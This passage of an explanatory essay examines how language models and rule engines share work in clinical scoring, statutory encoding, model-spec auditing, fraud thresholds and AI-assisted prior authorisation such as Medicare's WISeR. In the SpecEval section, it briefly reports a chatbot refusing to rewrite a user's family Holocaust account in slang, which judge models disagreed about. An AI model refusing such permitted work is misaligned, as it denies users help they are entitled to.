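A hybrid pipeline would have a model read the patient's notes and supply those numbers. Early tests usually had the model work out the whole score. *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain* (Heston and Lewis, 2024) tested ChatGPT-4 on simulated patients, including 10,000 for HEART. Its scores correlated closely with the true ones (0.928). But for patients with the same true score, on HEART or on an older scale called TIMI, it gave a different answer 45 to 48% of the time. Scores can correlate well overall even if they are often off by a point, and a one-point error can change a 3 to a 4.

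That model is several generations old, and a result like this doesn't show whether it got the facts, the formula or the addition wrong. Later researchers separated these errors using MedCalc-Bench, a public test of 55 medical calculators with about 1,050 questions, each paired with a patient's case notes. The original marking checks only the final answer and accepts answers within 5% for some calculators. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used another model to mark each step and allowed less rounding. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, because some of its right answers came from wrong steps.

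They then let the models look up the correct formula and had them write code to do the arithmetic. The table shows how errors changed for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

| Type of error | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 426 | 74 | −83% |
| Wrong or invented formula | 757 | 170 | −78% |
| Clinical meaning misjudged | 305 | 223 | −27% |
| Wrong value taken from the notes | 301 | 237 | −21% |

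The counts are approximate, because the marking model agreed with medical experts only about three quarters of the time on most types of error, but the pattern is clear enough. The lookup and code removed about four fifths of the mistakes in arithmetic and formulas, which a rule engine would prevent anyway. They did much less to reduce mistakes in reading and judgment, such as treating "trace ascites" (a little fluid in the abdomen) as no fluid.

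On point-based scores such as HEART, GPT-4o did better with one worked example (62%) than with the lookup and code (51%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the example also shows how to turn a patient's notes into points, which the written rule does not.

Reading errors look smaller with newer models. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) put the calculator's specification in the prompt, which raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 52% to 82%. Krohn-Grimberghe then gave the remaining failures to GPT-5.2 and estimated that the best attainable accuracy was 95 to 97%. On this estimate, remembering the formula accounts for about 30 percentage points of the test's difficulty, arithmetic for 5 to 13, and extracting the facts for only 3 to 5. In a pipeline with a rule engine, the model doesn't have to remember the formula or do the arithmetic,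 so most of the remaining difficulty is extraction.

### Errors in the answer key

Those percentages measure agreement with the benchmark's answers, many of which were probably wrong. GPT-4 had extracted the facts for each answer, and scripts had calculated the scores from those facts. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had five runs of a newer model recalculate each answer from the notes alone, and kept a new answer only if the runs largely agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the original test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate.

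Three physicians then divided 50 of the most disputed cases among themselves and scored them, mostly without seeing either answer. They agreed with the original answer in 20% of cases and with the new one in 74%. These cases were chosen because the two answers differed, so the percentages are not error rates for the whole test. Because only one physician scored each case, some of the 26% that did not match the new answer may be cases on which two physicians would also have disagreed.

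Wrong answers can also spread to other models through training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, changing only which set of answers earned a reward. On the 50 cases, the copy trained on the new answers matched the physicians 52% of the time, compared with 38% for the copy trained on the original answers.

The benchmark's code also had errors. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20, including one in how it scored hardened arteries for HEART. In the code for an index of patients' other illnesses, "disease" was misspelled in a field name, so every patient with liver disease silently lost the points for it. A rule engine running this code would give the same wrong total every time, so a replay would not reveal the error.

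### When the notes don't mention an item

Some questions Ye and colleagues flagged had no answer because the notes left out something the calculator needs. MedCalc-Bench usually treats an unmentioned finding as absent or normal, but a doctor who writes nothing about coughing up blood may have asked and heard "no", or may not have asked.

Vera Zúñiga tested an alternative that keeps "unknown" as a value of its own. A model marks each item as present, absent or unknown, with a quotation that the software checks. The software then works out the lowest and highest totals still possible:

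$$\text{lowest} = \text{known points} + \text{fewest points the unknown items could add}$$

$$\text{highest} = \text{known points} + \text{most points the unknown items could add}$$

For example, a patient might have 2 HEART points from the four components other than troponin and no troponin result in the notes. Troponin can add 0, 1 or 2 points, so the total is between 2 and 4. That range covers both low and moderate risk, so the software prompts for the result. If it had recorded the missing test as normal, the patient would have scored 2 and counted as low-risk. If the other components had totaled 0, the range would have been 0 to 2, which is low risk whatever the result, and the software would not have prompted for it.

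Asking one question at a time can make later questions unnecessary. If a patient has 1 known point and both history and troponin are missing, the possible score ranges from 1 to 5. If the troponin result is then normal, the range shrinks to 1 to 3 and nobody has to score the history.

Vera Zúñiga compared four approaches on 1,200 invented emergency cases covering HEART, Wells, PERC and three other calculators. In half of the cases, the notes left the risk category open. In three of the approaches, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the notes and code did the rest. In the fourth, Claude Opus 5.5 handled the whole case, including asking the questions. A simulated doctor answered correctly whenever the information existed.

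| | Ask about every gap | Ask only if it matters | Treat gaps as normal | Opus alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 99.4% | 99.4% | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Questions per case | 1.78 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Answered while the category was still open | 0% | 0% | 40.0% | 0.2% |
| Category too low | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.1% |

Treating missing information as normal put about one patient in twelve in too low a category. Asking only the questions that could affect the result was as accurate as asking them all, and took about half as many questions. Opus was just as accurate, and on messier notes it beat the version that relied on Haiku, so Vera Zúñiga doesn't claim that separating reading from rules improves accuracy. The advantages of separating them are that the code never answers too early and that a model small enough to run on a laptop can do the reading.

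The results changed when the simulated doctor sometimes didn't know the answer or got it wrong. Treating gaps as normal then had the highest overall accuracy, 88.0% against 87.0% for the two approaches that asked questions and 83.5% for Opus, because undecided cases score zero and filling gaps with "normal" rarely leaves a case undecided. It still put 8.4% of patients in too low a category, compared with 0.3% for the approaches that asked, so a hospital that chose its software by overall accuracy would have picked the most dangerous option.

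Real notes often omit information that decision rules need. In 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench, the documented facts were enough to determine the category only 52% of the time. The figure was 90% for PERC, probably because a single positive finding is enough to fail the rule, and 13% for HEART, which needs all five components. Treating missing information as normal gave the right HEART category in just 22% of reports.

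The invented cases are a weak test of the subjective items, though, because a model wrote each note from a fact sheet and stated the recorded findings exactly. Haiku had to find the history score more than judge it. In the real reports, Haiku's findings matched the benchmark's in 90% of instances for PERC but only 73% for HEART. Errors in the benchmark may explain some of that gap, but HEART is also the score that requires a reader to form an impression.

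When nobody can supply a missing fact, Vera Zúñiga recommends assuming the highest risk still possible. That is a reasonable default in an emergency department, where a wrong assumption of high risk usually leads to an unnecessary test. The home-care allowance has no equally obvious safe assumption. If the applicant is old enough and needs substantial help, but no document mentions who lives with her, the council can ask her. If she doesn't reply, it must risk either paying someone who is ineligible or refusing someone who qualifies. Someone at the council should openly choose which risk to take and write that choice into the rules.

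The same arithmetic could also be used when an item is disputed instead of missing. Suppose a patient has 2 points from the other four HEART components, and one doctor would give the history 1 point and another 2. If the software recorded only one doctor's answer, the total would be 3 or 4 depending on the doctor. If it recorded both, it would log the total as "3 to 4, depending on history", and a reviewer could see that the decision to send the patient home depended on a doctor's impression of the history.

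## Settling which rule governs

Suppose the council's scheme has two more rules. One stops payment while a recipient is in hospital, and the other continues payment for the first four weeks of any absence from home. If a recipient spends two weeks in hospital, the rules conflict, even though nobody disputes the dates or the meaning of "hospital". Lawyers often prefer the more specific of two rules, but that doesn't help here because one is more specific about the place and the other about the length of time.

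Someone has to rank the two rules. Let $H$ mean that she is in hospital and $W$ that she has been away for four weeks or less. For hospital stays, a programmer could write either of these:

$$\text{pay} = A \land B \land C \land (\lnot H \lor W)$$

$$\text{pay} = A \land B \land C \land \lnot H$$

The first version pays her and the second does not. Whichever the programmer picks will apply to every recipient until somebody changes the code. If the council instead puts both rules in a prompt as ordinary sentences, the model has to rank them again for each hospital stay and may not always rank them the same way.

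### Choices that coders have to make

Real statutes contain gaps like this. Section 121 of the US tax code lets a married couple exclude up to $500,000 of profit on the sale of their home. If they don't meet the conditions for that limit, they add together their individual limits of up to $250,000 each. Couples who sell early because of a new job get a reduced exclusion, based on whichever limit "is applicable". The statute does not specify which limit applies when only one spouse fully qualifies.

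Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, give the example of a husband who had lived in his house since 1996 and a wife who had lived there for a year when her job moved. On one reading of the statute their limit is $500,000, and on the other it is $375,000 (all of his $250,000 and half of hers). Tax regulations have since adopted the second reading, but a programmer working from the statute alone would have had to choose between them.

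GPT-4o detected the conflict under only one of three prompting strategies. A logic program that the researchers refined with GPT-5's help detected it every time, but they had already written both readings into the program. The program only had to determine which couples the ambiguity affected, which is easier than detecting that the phrase is ambiguous.

Some programming languages make this choice harder to overlook. In Catala, a language designed for statutes, a program cannot run until the coder states which of two potentially conflicting rules prevails. Lawyers who can read the code can then check the ranking. In a user study described in *Catala* (2021), seven French lawyers answered yes when asked whether they could certify that a piece of code did exactly what the law says. The researchers had planted a bug in the code, and two of the seven found it. The researchers considered this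 encouraging after a two-hour course, and the code concerned American tax law, which the lawyers did not know well. But a council that relied on this kind of review could still approve a wrong rule.

### Separate encodings of the same law

Encoding a law requires judgment, so competent coders can produce different programs from the same text. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. Exact agreement was between 0% and 10% for the terms they defined and 0% for the rules. When the researchers counted terms and rules with the same meaning as matches, agreement rose to about 50% for terms but only 3% for rules. In a second phase, the coders first agreed on a common set of terms. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against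 Independent Records* (2026) reports that the coders diverged unless they had taken this step.

The 3% figure probably exaggerates the practical problem, because two programs can divide a law into different rules and still decide every case the same way. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) compared programs by their decisions instead. They had each of nine models encode ten provisions of European Union law as a tree of conditions. One of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. A solver then searched each pair of trees for combinations of facts on which the two gave different answers.

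Of the 360 pairs, 304 shared enough conditions for a useful comparison, and about half of those disagreed on at least one combination of facts. Pairs that shared more conditions did not have noticeably fewer disagreements. The researchers counted possible combinations rather than real cases, so a pair could count as disagreeing even if it differed only on situations that hardly ever occur. The models saw only the text of one article, without the definitions, guidance and case law that a lawyer would consult.

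Even so, some of the disagreements were serious. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain systems that infer a person's race from biometric data, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. Vernie and Grabmair describe a company selling such a system to the police. Four of the models' encodings allowed it because they treated law enforcement as an exception in its own right. The other four prohibited it because they also required the data to have been acquired lawfully. Legal commentators disagree about the same clause.

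Another disagreement arose because one model misread a rule about who must prove that a consumer negotiated a contract term, and added it as an extra condition the consumer had to meet. The comparison revealed this mistake only because other encodings got the point right.

Official software can also contain a wrong choice. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of electronic vote counting in New South Wales, Australia. The legislation left it unclear which transfer of votes was the "last" when several candidates won seats at the same count. The official specification contradicted itself about this, and the certified software followed the defective version, which changed the result of a council election.

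### Chains of exceptions

Ranking gets harder when exceptions have exceptions of their own. The invented spacecraft law used by Simpson and colleagues requires crew members to have 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with at least 1,000 hours is always exempt. In logical notation:

$$\text{qualified} = (\text{hours} \ge 500 \land \text{licence}) \lor (\text{age} \ge 60 \land \lnot\text{orbital}) \lor (\text{hours} \ge 1000)$$

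A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies under the last part. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 gave the right answer every time. The researchers then added a warning to the prompt about chains of exceptions and told the model to consider each exemption separately. Opus 4.6's wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but it wrongly accepted 20 people, so its score dropped from 61 of 68 to 44.

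By April, with the original prompt, Opus 4.6 answered 67 of the 68 questions correctly and the newer Opus 4.7 answered them all. Both models and GPT-5.4 also got all 74 questions right on a longer chain from construction insurance. Simpson and colleagues therefore wrote 20 harder insurance cases:

| System | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Rule engine | 20 |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort | 20 |
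| GPT-5.4, default setting | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 |

Differences of one or two cases are weak evidence that good models cannot follow a chain of exceptions, especially now that newer models have replaced these models. The case for the engine now depends more on its stability, because it will treat next year's applicants exactly as it treats this year's.

That stability also preserves mistakes. Suppose a coder applied the limit on orbital missions to both exemptions:

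$$(\text{hours} \ge 500 \land \text{licence}) \lor \big((\text{age} \ge 60 \lor \text{hours} \ge 1000) \land \lnot\text{orbital}\big)$$

A pilot with 1,200 hours and no licence would then fail to qualify for any orbital mission, however often anyone replayed the case. Simpson and colleagues concede that wrongly formalised rules produce "incorrect but deterministic results". They require the rules to pass test cases written by subject experts before use. These tests would catch the misplaced limit only if one of them covered an experienced but unlicensed pilot on an orbital mission. Comparing two independent encodings, as Vernie and Grabmair did, could help to find such cases.

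There is still a good argument for making these choices once, in code. Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, had a model translate a legal text into a graph that ordinary software could run for every case. They report near-perfect consistency, and computing costs more than 90% lower when there are many cases. If the code ranks the rules wrongly, the error affects everyone, but a tribunal that finds it can have the code corrected.

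### How annotators rank principles

AI developers write many of their rules in prose, including principles for how a chatbot should behave. They then have people or models choose the better of two answers to the same question, and use those choices to help train the chatbot. If one answer is more helpful and the other more cautious, whoever chooses also ranks two principles, usually without recording the ranking.

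Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude alignment discretion, drawing on the debate between Hart and Dworkin about judges. To measure it, they first work out which answer fits each principle better. For a principle $c$, the value $p_c$ is 1 if the first answer fits better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if there is no clear difference. Each pair of answers then falls into one of three groups:

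- **Consensus.** At least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
- **Conflict.** Two principles favour different answers.
- **Indifference.** No principle favours either answer.

The annotator's own choice, $p_a$, uses the same scale. When the principles agree, an annotator has no need of discretion, so Buyl and colleagues call a choice against the consensus arbitrary. The arbitrariness of annotator $a$ is

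$$\text{DA}(a) = \Pr(\text{some } c \text{ has } p_a p_c = -1 \mid \text{consensus and } p_a \ne 0)$$

When two principles $c$ and $d$ conflict, the annotator's choice shows which one prevailed. The supremacy of $c$ over $d$ is the share of such conflicts in which the annotator sided with $c$:

$$\text{PS}_{c>d}(a) = \Pr(p_a p_c = 1 \mid p_c p_d = -1 \text{ and } p_a \ne 0)$$

To turn these comparisons into a single ranking, the researchers borrow from chess ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. Each principle gets a weight $w$, chosen so that the following holds as closely as possible, with more importance given to pairs of principles that conflict often:

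$$\text{PS}_{c>d}(a) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_c - w_d)}}$$

If one principle's weight is 1 higher than another's, the annotator should side with it in about 73% of conflicts between the two. Two annotators' rankings can then be compared by counting the pairs of principles they rank in opposite order.

The researchers applied these measures to two public collections of human choices, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles from an earlier project, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair fitted each principle better. The principles conflicted on only 15–20% of the pairs. The table includes reward models, which developers train to predict human choices and then use to train chatbots.

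| Annotator | Against consensus, HH | Against consensus, PKU | Ranking differs from people's, HH | Ranking differs from people's, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model (Llama 3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with a reward model | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B, trained with a reward model | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
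| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

GPT-4o's low rate of arbitrariness means little, because the consensus came from its own judgments. I also think "arbitrary" is too strong a word for the human choices. Neither dataset came with a full list of its guiding principles, so the researchers applied a list that the annotators had not used. An annotator who went against the consensus may have had a good reason that was not on the list, or may have read "cruelty" differently from GPT-4o.

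When principles conflicted in HH-RLHF, people most often favored the ones about rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, which makes sense for data about avoiding harm. No principle won every conflict. The reward models learned this ranking fairly well, but the small chatbots trained with them did not. Llama's ranking differed from the human one by 69.0% before that training and 71.2% after it, a change well within the margin of error.

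All these models are now old, so the percentages probably do not describe current ones. The method could still be useful to a council that asks assessors both to protect applicants from harm and to respect their independence. The council could use a few hundred past decisions to estimate which aim assessors usually put first, even if none of them wrote it down.

### One specification, different verdicts

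Developers now publish documents much longer than a list of 21 principles. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave and ranks its sections by authority. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole document and had them judge whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with it.

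Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the answers, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%. Kappa for all three judges was 0.42, which the researchers call moderate. Claude found a problem with 48.1% of the answers, while o3 and Gemini each found one with about 36%. The researchers designed the questions to force a choice between two values, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary requests.

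*SpecEval* (2025) describes audits in which one model scores whether another follows its developer's specification. In one case, a user asked a chatbot to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the chatbot declined. Gemini judged the refusal compliant because the specification lets the assistant push back politely against requests that run counter to the user's interests. Claude judged it a violation because the specification lets users have their own texts transformed. The judges disagreed about which passage governed, so the result of such an audit may depend on which model scores it.

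The specification's ranking settles some conflicts, but not those between rules of equal rank. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) divided the document into 405 rules, 190 of them at the top level. They had a model look for situations where two rules of the same rank applied and no answer could satisfy both. The model proposed 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five by hand.

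In one of the five conflicts, a user submits code containing a syntax error and asks the model only to add explanatory comments and to reply with nothing but code. One rule requires the model to leave everything else unchanged, and another requires it to produce code that runs. Xie and colleagues reported the conflicts to the specification's developers, who responded positively and began discussing them. Five is a minimum because the search grouped rules by topic and did not test every pair.

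### The effect of surrounding rules

A single model can also judge a rule differently depending on what else is in the prompt. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models a simplified version of OpenAI's specification with 57 rules. For each of 500 conversations, the models judged the full set in one call and each rule in a separate call. A verdict counted as 1 for a violation, ½ for "unsure" and 0 for no violation. If $Y_C$ is the verdict on the full set and $Y_i$ the separate verdict on rule $i$, a model is inconsistent whenever

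$$Y_C \ne \max_i Y_i$$

In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when asked only about the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules.

Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of this rise comes from having more rules. If each rule independently had a 2% chance of being judged violated on its own but not as part of the full set, 57 rules would produce at least one such inconsistency in 68% of conversations. But chance would not explain why the models were almost always more lenient when they saw the full set. Some leniency may be correct, since one rule can properly limit another, as the four-week rule might limit the hospital rule, but nobody told the models which rules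 could do this.

A log would not reveal the problem. When the models had to list a verdict for every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the listed ones. An auditor would see 57 findings and a conclusion that followed from them, with no sign that some findings would have been different if the model had considered those rules alone.

Requiring that list made three models more consistent with their separate verdicts and two less consistent. Training worked better, reducing one model's inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5%. Liao and colleagues also had software rewrite the rules, much as He and colleagues had done to reduce disagreement among readers. The two best versions added explicit statements about which rules take priority and which have exemptions. They made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations newly consistent, while 4.0% became inconsistent.

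Those added statements do in prose what a programmer does by choosing between the two formulas for hospital stays. More consistent verdicts do not show that the software chose the priority the council would want. Liao and colleagues advise having people check every rewritten set of rules.

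## Scores and thresholds that feed the rules

A rule such as "review the payment if its fraud score is 0.75 or more" depends on judgment, because a model had to produce the score and someone had to choose the cut-off. Any rule engine can then apply the rule, since it has no vague words and no exceptions to rank.

### A payment that scored 0.72

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a payment that scores 0.72, passes without review because the cut-off is 0.75, and later proves fraudulent. A replay would show that the rule engine did its job. To find out what went wrong, an investigator would have to reconstruct:

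- the score, including the model version and the data it received at the time
- the cut-off then in force, and why someone thought 0.75 was right for this type of payment
- who was responsible for each of them

The last item is often awkward because data scientists usually maintain the model while a business or compliance team maintains the rules, and neither team may fully understand how the model and rules interact. Their systems may also log in different formats and delete records at different times, so an investigator could find the score but not the reason for the cut-off.

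Bad inputs can also make the score wrong. In another of Solozobov's examples, a payment that should score 0.85 gets 0.62 because the customer's data is out of date. The log correctly records 0.62, and the entry looks like that of a harmless payment. When a bank wrongly stops a payment, the customer usually complains and someone opens a case file. When it wrongly passes one, there may be no further record until somebody notices the loss. Solozobov adds that wrongly flagging people can be just as hard to detect if they have no practical way to appeal, as with some automated welfare suspensions.

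Solozobov also rates how much of the necessary evidence different designs produce without extra logging. Rule engines provide five of six types, hybrids three, and a conventional model with a human reviewer one. Hybrids get full credit for recording the decision boundary because the rules contain the cut-off. But the rules record only the number, 0.75, so someone still has to write down the reason for it. These ratings are one independent researcher's analysis, based on a framework from the researcher's own earlier papers rather than a survey of real logs.

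### What moving the cut-off changes

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent, and its reviewers recognise every fraud they see. These invented figures show what the same model would do at four cut-offs.

| Review if score is at least | Payments reviewed | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest payments delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 900 | 90 | 10 | 810 |
| 0.70 | 400 | 80 | 20 | 320 |
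| 0.75 | 250 | 70 | 30 | 180 |
| 0.90 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.70 would catch the payment that scored 0.72 and nine other frauds. It would also add 150 reviews, 140 of them of honest payments. If a review costs the bank $10 and an average fraud costs it $200, the extra reviews cost $1,500 and save $2,000, so the bank gains $500. But if each delay also costs an honest customer $5, the total cost rises to $2,200, which is more than the saving. The right cut-off therefore depends on whether the bank counts its customers' losses as well as its own, a choice it would still have to make with a better model.

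It is tempting to read 0.72 as a 72% chance of fraud. In this example, only 10 of the 150 payments between 0.70 and 0.75 are fraudulent, or about 7%. Solozobov notes that models' confidence scores are uncalibrated by default, meaning that they need not match real frequencies. If a score $s$ were a true probability, a bank that considered only its own costs would review a payment whenever

$$s \times L > c$$

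where $L$ is the loss from a fraud and $c$ the cost of a review. With the figures above, the cut-off would be 10/200, or 0.05. For a score that isn't a probability, the bank has to look at how many past payments in each band turned out to be fraudulent, and it will undercount frauds among the payments it never reviewed.

Retraining the model can also change what a cut-off does. If a new version gives most payments slightly lower scores, fewer will reach 0.75 and the bank will miss more fraud, although nobody has edited the rule.

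### EviCore's adjustable threshold

American health insurers often require doctors to get permission before giving certain treatments, a process called prior authorisation. Many outsource these decisions to EviCore, which is owned by the insurer Cigna and reviews requests for plans covering about 100 million people. Written medical guidelines set out what EviCore should approve.

In October 2024, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that a model scores each request before anyone compares it with the guidelines. According to former employees, the score estimates the chance of approval. If the score is high enough, the software approves the request at once. Otherwise, the request goes to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can refuse it. Five former employees said that EviCore could adjust the cut-off, which some insiders called "the dial". A request with an 80% chance of approval would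 pass automatically with a cut-off of 75% but go to reviewers with a cut-off of 95%.

Moving the cut-off can change the number of refusals as well as the amount of work. The software may approve requests that don't meet the guidelines and that reviewers would have caught, or reviewers may refuse requests that do meet them. Only the amount of work would change if the guidelines gave one clear answer for every request and both the software and the reviewers always found it. A former account executive told ProPublica that human reviewers can pick up a "gray area" the algorithm might miss, and that this was how to increase the denial rate. By this account, the cut-off determines how many doubtful cases reach a reviewer who may decide them against the patient.

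The reviewers may also have little time. Gail Miller, a doctor who worked at EviCore for nine months, said her supervisor required her to decide at least 15 cases an hour and that she often reviewed requests outside her specialty.

EviCore has a financial interest in where the cut-off is set. Under some of its contracts, it takes on the cost of a type of care and keeps some or all of what it saves. Former employees said that some insurers asked for plans that sent more cases to review, and that EviCore sometimes adjusted the algorithm without its clients' knowledge because it needed to show more savings. When doctors or employers complained about refusals, it could move the cut-off to send fewer cases to review. A patient's chances of approval might therefore depend on the state of a contract, and a log that recorded only the guideline and the doctor's finding would not show this.

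Cigna replied that EviCore uses algorithms only to speed up approval of appropriate care, and that the teams that develop the algorithms work separately from the reviewers. EviCore said its decisions rest solely on its guidelines, and that it interprets them the same way for every client. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, thought that changing the number of manual reviews did not appear to break any standard, but he was troubled by contracts that reward lower spending.

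Most of the people interviewed were anonymous, and the reporting does not measure how many refusals came from moving the cut-off. EviCore refused almost 20% of requests in Arkansas, in full or in part, compared with about 7% in federal Medicare Advantage plans. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of moving the cut-off, because EviCore specialises in expensive procedures that insurers particularly want to check.

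Reviews can also reduce spending by leading doctors to make fewer requests. EviCore's figures showed that requests for cardiology scans in Vermont fell by 38% in a little over a year. The company attributes such drops to doctors learning what is appropriate, while doctors attribute them to the difficulty of fighting refusals. An audit trail can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't include requests that doctors never sent.

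### Medicare's WISeR programme

Original Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, has traditionally paid for most treatments without requiring advance permission. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year test of prior authorisation in six states. In the test, called WISeR, technology companies use AI to help review requests for services such as spinal steroid injections and knee surgery for arthritis. If a doctor does not ask in advance, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

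The coverage rules have not changed. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the companies should approve requests automatically wherever possible, but a clinician must review every refusal. Private Medicare Advantage plans already work under a similar restriction. CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites a regulation that requires a doctor or other qualified professional to review the decision before a plan refuses a request on medical grounds.

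CMS has a reasonable case for stricter checks. Unnecessary procedures can hurt patients as well as waste money, and CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is wasteful. It also cites an evaluation of an earlier scheme for routine ambulance journeys, which found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

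The companies' pay is more controversial. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that a company can earn money when it refuses a request that does not meet the coverage rules. The amount starts from the average Medicare spending on the service in that region, and CMS then adjusts it, partly for the company's accuracy and speed. CMS argues that other terms discourage wrongful refusals:

- The company pays for processing every resubmitted request, and doctors can resubmit as often as they like.
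- It earns only one payment per patient for each service.
- It loses the payment if an appeal succeeds.
- CMS audits its decisions and can remove it from the programme.

These terms make it costly to refuse a patient whose doctor keeps resubmitting or appealing, but if the doctor gives up, only an audit could catch the refusal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records and found that a low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5–10%.

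The records also show that about a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until it was. In effect, it planned to set the cut-off for automatic approval at zero. In the first three months, Virtix, the Washington contractor, refused more requests than it approved. The two states had different doctors and services under review, so this contrast does not measure how strict the companies were. But Innovaccer's plan shows that approvals can depend on how ready the software is.

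Abe Sutton, the director of CMS's innovation centre, was asked about approval rates that were lower than those in Medicare Advantage. He said the agency expected some variation at the start, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Officials expect approvals to rise as doctors become familiar with the paperwork.

CMS also confronted four of the six companies in letters sent between January and March, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026). It told Virtix that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete decision letters, and questioned its pattern of refusals. It told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a letter, and told Zyter, in Arizona, that it had sent no letters at all. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter described its problems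 as technical and said they had not affected clinical review. The released records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

The letters show that a system can record decisions without telling the people affected what was decided or why, though Hanson points out that they do not establish that patients lost necessary care. EFF notes on its page about the lawsuit that outsiders still know little about how the companies' models work or what data they were trained on.

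The best early evidence on the programme's effects is a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*, whose main result Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. In the first six months, use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% in the six states relative to others, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of untargeted services did not change significantly, so the programme probably reduced the treatments it targeted. These services are generally low-value, but some patients benefit from them, and the totals don't measure whether those patients still received them.

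### Who decides when the rules stay the same

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress, had to decide whether the notice that launched WISeR counted as a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress. The health department argued that the notice was not a rule because it was guidance and left the coverage criteria unchanged.

GAO rejected this argument in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). Regional contractors still formally approve or refuse each claim, but they must follow the technology company's finding, so the notice effectively transferred the power to decide. New decision-makers with different tools and a different kind of pay could reach different results under the same criteria. GAO acknowledged the clinician safeguard and said the actual effect on decisions was still unclear.

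WISeR remains in force as of early December 2026. In April, CMS delayed two of the planned services, deep brain stimulation and a spinal procedure, to allow more time for preparation, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Hanson reports that in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. In June, a House committee had approved a bill that included a ban on funding the programme, but the bill stalled. The government's temporary funding law expires on 11 December, so the next spending bill could still stop WISeR.

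CMS also plans to exempt doctors from most reviews for a fixed period if their requests meet the coverage rules often enough. This would spare reliable doctors a lot of paperwork, but CMS would have to choose a threshold approval rate for the exemption. If it chose 90%, a doctor at 89% and another at 91% would face very different procedures for identical patients.

### Caseworkers' impressions as numbers

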